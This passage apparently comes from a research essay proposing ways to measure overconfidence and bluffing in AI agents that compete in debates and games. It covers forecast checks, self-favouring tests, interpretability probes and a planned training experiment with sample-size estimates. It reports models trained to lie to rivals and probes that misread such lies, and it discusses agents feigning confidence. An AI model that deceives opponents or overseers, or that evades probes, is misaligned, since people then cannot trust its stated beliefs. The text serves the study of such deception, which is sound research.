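As in the debates between copies, researchers can also check whether the two sides' private forecasts of winning sum to more than 100% on average. If draws are possible, the sum must include the chance of a draw.

This check misses errors that cancel out. If two equally good agents forecast 75% and 25%, they pass, although both are 25 points off. Something similar happened when Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their chance of winning was 50%. The opening bets averaged exactly 50% across all models, but GPT-4o mini's averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 36%, when each model's average should have been 50%. Researchers should therefore run the check separately for each model.

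An agent's side or turn order can also affect its chances of winning. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, AI judges picked the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. Accurate forecasts would be about 70% for that side and 30% for the other, even if both debaters were copies of the same agent. Researchers should have an agent play both sides equally often before they take 50% as its true win rate.

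If competing agents' forecasts of their own chances of winning sum to more than 100%, that doesn't prove they favour themselves, since they may just be bad at probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests models for contradictory forecasts that would let someone bet against them and profit whatever happened. In a task with no opponent, GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. On 48 of those occasions, its contradictions allowed a profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked. To separate self-favouring from poor probability judgement, researchers could ask an agent about a contest between two other agents, using a separate question for each side's chance of winning. If those forecasts also sum to more than 100%, self-favouring doesn't explain all of the original excess.

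### Changing the role, the training stage and the opponent

An agent might overrate itself only while competing. To test this, researchers could ask the agent to forecast the result during the contest, and again after telling it that it no longer has a side to defend. They could also ask a copy of the agent for a forecast based on the transcript with the names removed. If the agent rates a case more highly only when the case carries its own name, it is favouring itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* makes a similar comparison by presenting the same answer as the model's own or as the user's.

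Neither setting measures belief perfectly. An agent may give a high forecast in role as part of its performance, and a modest forecast given afterwards may miss an error that affects only its play. Private bets made during the contest would help, because an agent that was only feigning confidence would have to risk money to keep doing so. The gap between roles may exist before training, as it did in the Old Bailey prosecutors, so the important result is how much training widens it.

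Saved versions from successive stages of training can show when each kind of confidence begins to rise. But the agent's arguments and opponents change over the same period. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by having every saved version judge the same sets of claims. For forecasts, researchers could save partial records of a few hundred contests with known results and ask each version for the odds that the agent's side won. If later versions give better odds on identical records, their judgement has changed. They would, however, be judging an earlier version's play, which may differ from judging their own.

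Tests against people and unrelated models can reveal errors that don't show up in self-play, even in the sum of the two forecasts. But an agent may misjudge an unfamiliar opponent only because it has never played a similar one, as happened to KataGo. Researchers could show the agent examples of the opponent's play and results, then ask for a new forecast. This should reduce an error caused by ignorance, but might do little to reduce a bias that training had rewarded.

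### Reading confidence from inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the model from that activity. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The best probes were more than 90% accurate, but probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance.

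A lie-detecting probe could at most detect an agent that knowingly overstates its chances of success. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for such a probe as a model with an internal feature that must activate whenever the model lies. To detect an agent that sincerely overestimates its chances, researchers would need a probe that recovered the agent's estimate, which they could compare with its results.

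*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that training that probe is harder than it looks. A prompt gives a model a secret, either 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the secret from conversations with allies then got the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

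The model's internal activity still encoded the secret. The probe trained only on conversations with allies could have learned to detect either the secret or the correct reply, because with allies the two are always the same. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activity, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

The same problem applies to confidence. When an agent has no reason to bluff, the confidence it expresses matches the confidence it holds. A probe trained only on such conversations might learn to detect what the agent is about to claim. It would then output 80% for the bluffer, making the bluffer look sincere. The training examples should therefore include cases where the two differ, such as instructions to claim an 80% chance when the evidence supports 50%. Even this might not be enough, because Jayabahu's prompts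 stated the secret outright, whereas an agent has to work out its own chance of winning.

Comparing probes over the course of training is also risky. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the same instructions and trials, one newly trained and one carried over from other instructions. Both were perfect on conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. Retraining a probe at every stage could therefore make the model's beliefs appear to change when they haven't. Keeping the old probe is risky too, because training may change how the model stores the information.

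Debate adds a further complication because debaters must argue for their assigned side. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models role-playing characters who contradict the facts, and documents failures. Even if a probe found an accurate estimate inside an overconfident agent, the agent might not be using it. Researchers could check by altering that internal signal and seeing whether the agent's bets change.

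### An experiment that could decide between the hypotheses

To find out what causes overconfidence, researchers would have to train agents that start out identical and differ only in the contests they face. In one suitable game, two agents see a set of problems and some evidence of each other's ability, exchange messages, and decide whether to claim a prize of 100 points. If only one claims it, that agent gets the prize. If both do, they solve the problems, the agent with the higher score wins the prize, and both lose points for competing. The reward is the number of points earned, and should not include any of the three confidence measures, because a measure used as a training target may stop measuring belief.

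The researchers would vary three things:

- **The opponent.** Some agents face a live opponent that reads their messages and can back down. Others face recorded decisions and scores from the live games, which the agent's messages can't affect. Both groups get the same problems and the same amount of training.
- **The visibility of confidence.** Some live opponents see which contests the agent has entered before and at what stakes, while others see only its current message. Showing them the agent's private forecasts would defeat the purpose, because the agent would then have a reason to inflate those too.
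- **The cost of conflict.** A fight costs each side 30, 70 or 200 points.

After training, all the agents would take the three-part test with opponents that cannot withdraw. The hypotheses make different predictions:

| Change in training | Bluffing | Sincere error | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live opponent replaces a recorded one | Claims rise, while private forecasts and bets stay the same | Private forecasts and bets rise, usually along with claims | No difference |
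| Opponents can see past choices | Claims rise less, because past choices can expose a bluff | Private forecasts and bets rise further | No difference |
| Fights cost 200 points instead of 70 | Claims may change, but private forecasts don't | Private forecasts fall, perhaps to below the true chance | No difference |

The cost prediction comes from Johnson and Fowler's simulations, in which overconfidence spread when the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight. With a 100-point prize, overconfidence should therefore spread if a fight costs less than about 143 points. In Gannon and Zhang's model, equally able agents always fight over this prize if a fight costs less than 50 points and never do if it costs more than 100. Looking confident can deter rivals only between those values, so visibility should matter most at a cost of 70.

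The results might not match any one column. If live opponents made agents bet more boldly without changing their private forecasts or claims, competition would have made the agents more aggressive but not more overconfident. If agents with recorded opponents gave themselves a 64% chance of winning even contests and those with live opponents gave themselves 72%, ordinary training could account for 14 points of the excess over 50% and the live opponents for the other 8.

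### How many training runs it would take

A standard formula gives the number of independent measurements needed in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Opening bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates between copies had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting a shift of 5 points would therefore take 2 × 7.85 × 9, or about 141 measurements per group, and a shift of 2.5 points would take about 565.

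But 141 forecasts from one trained agent measure the result of only one training run, and chance can make another run with the same settings produce a different agent. Small changes in settings can also matter a great deal. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B learned to lie to rivals every time under one choice of step size and batch size, but under another it gave them the same answer whether the secret was 0 or 1.

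Suppose the average forecast varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run per group, even a million forecasts would leave a standard error of about 7 points in the difference between groups, which is larger than the shift the researchers are looking for. They would need about 17 runs per group, with 141 forecasts from each run. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, four or five runs per group might be enough. A pilot study could estimate this variation before the full experiment.

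The proposed experiment combines three kinds of opponent (recorded, live with past choices hidden, and live with past choices visible) with three costs of fighting, which makes nine versions of training. Six runs of each would give 54 runs, with 18 for each kind of opponent and 18 for each cost. Researchers would need more runs to test whether the effect of visibility depends on the cost of fighting. Small models would make the experiment affordable, since Wei and colleagues saw large changes in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters after only 100 training steps. However, small models may lack a stable estimate of their own chances, so a failure to find sincere overconfidence in them would be weak evidence about larger models.
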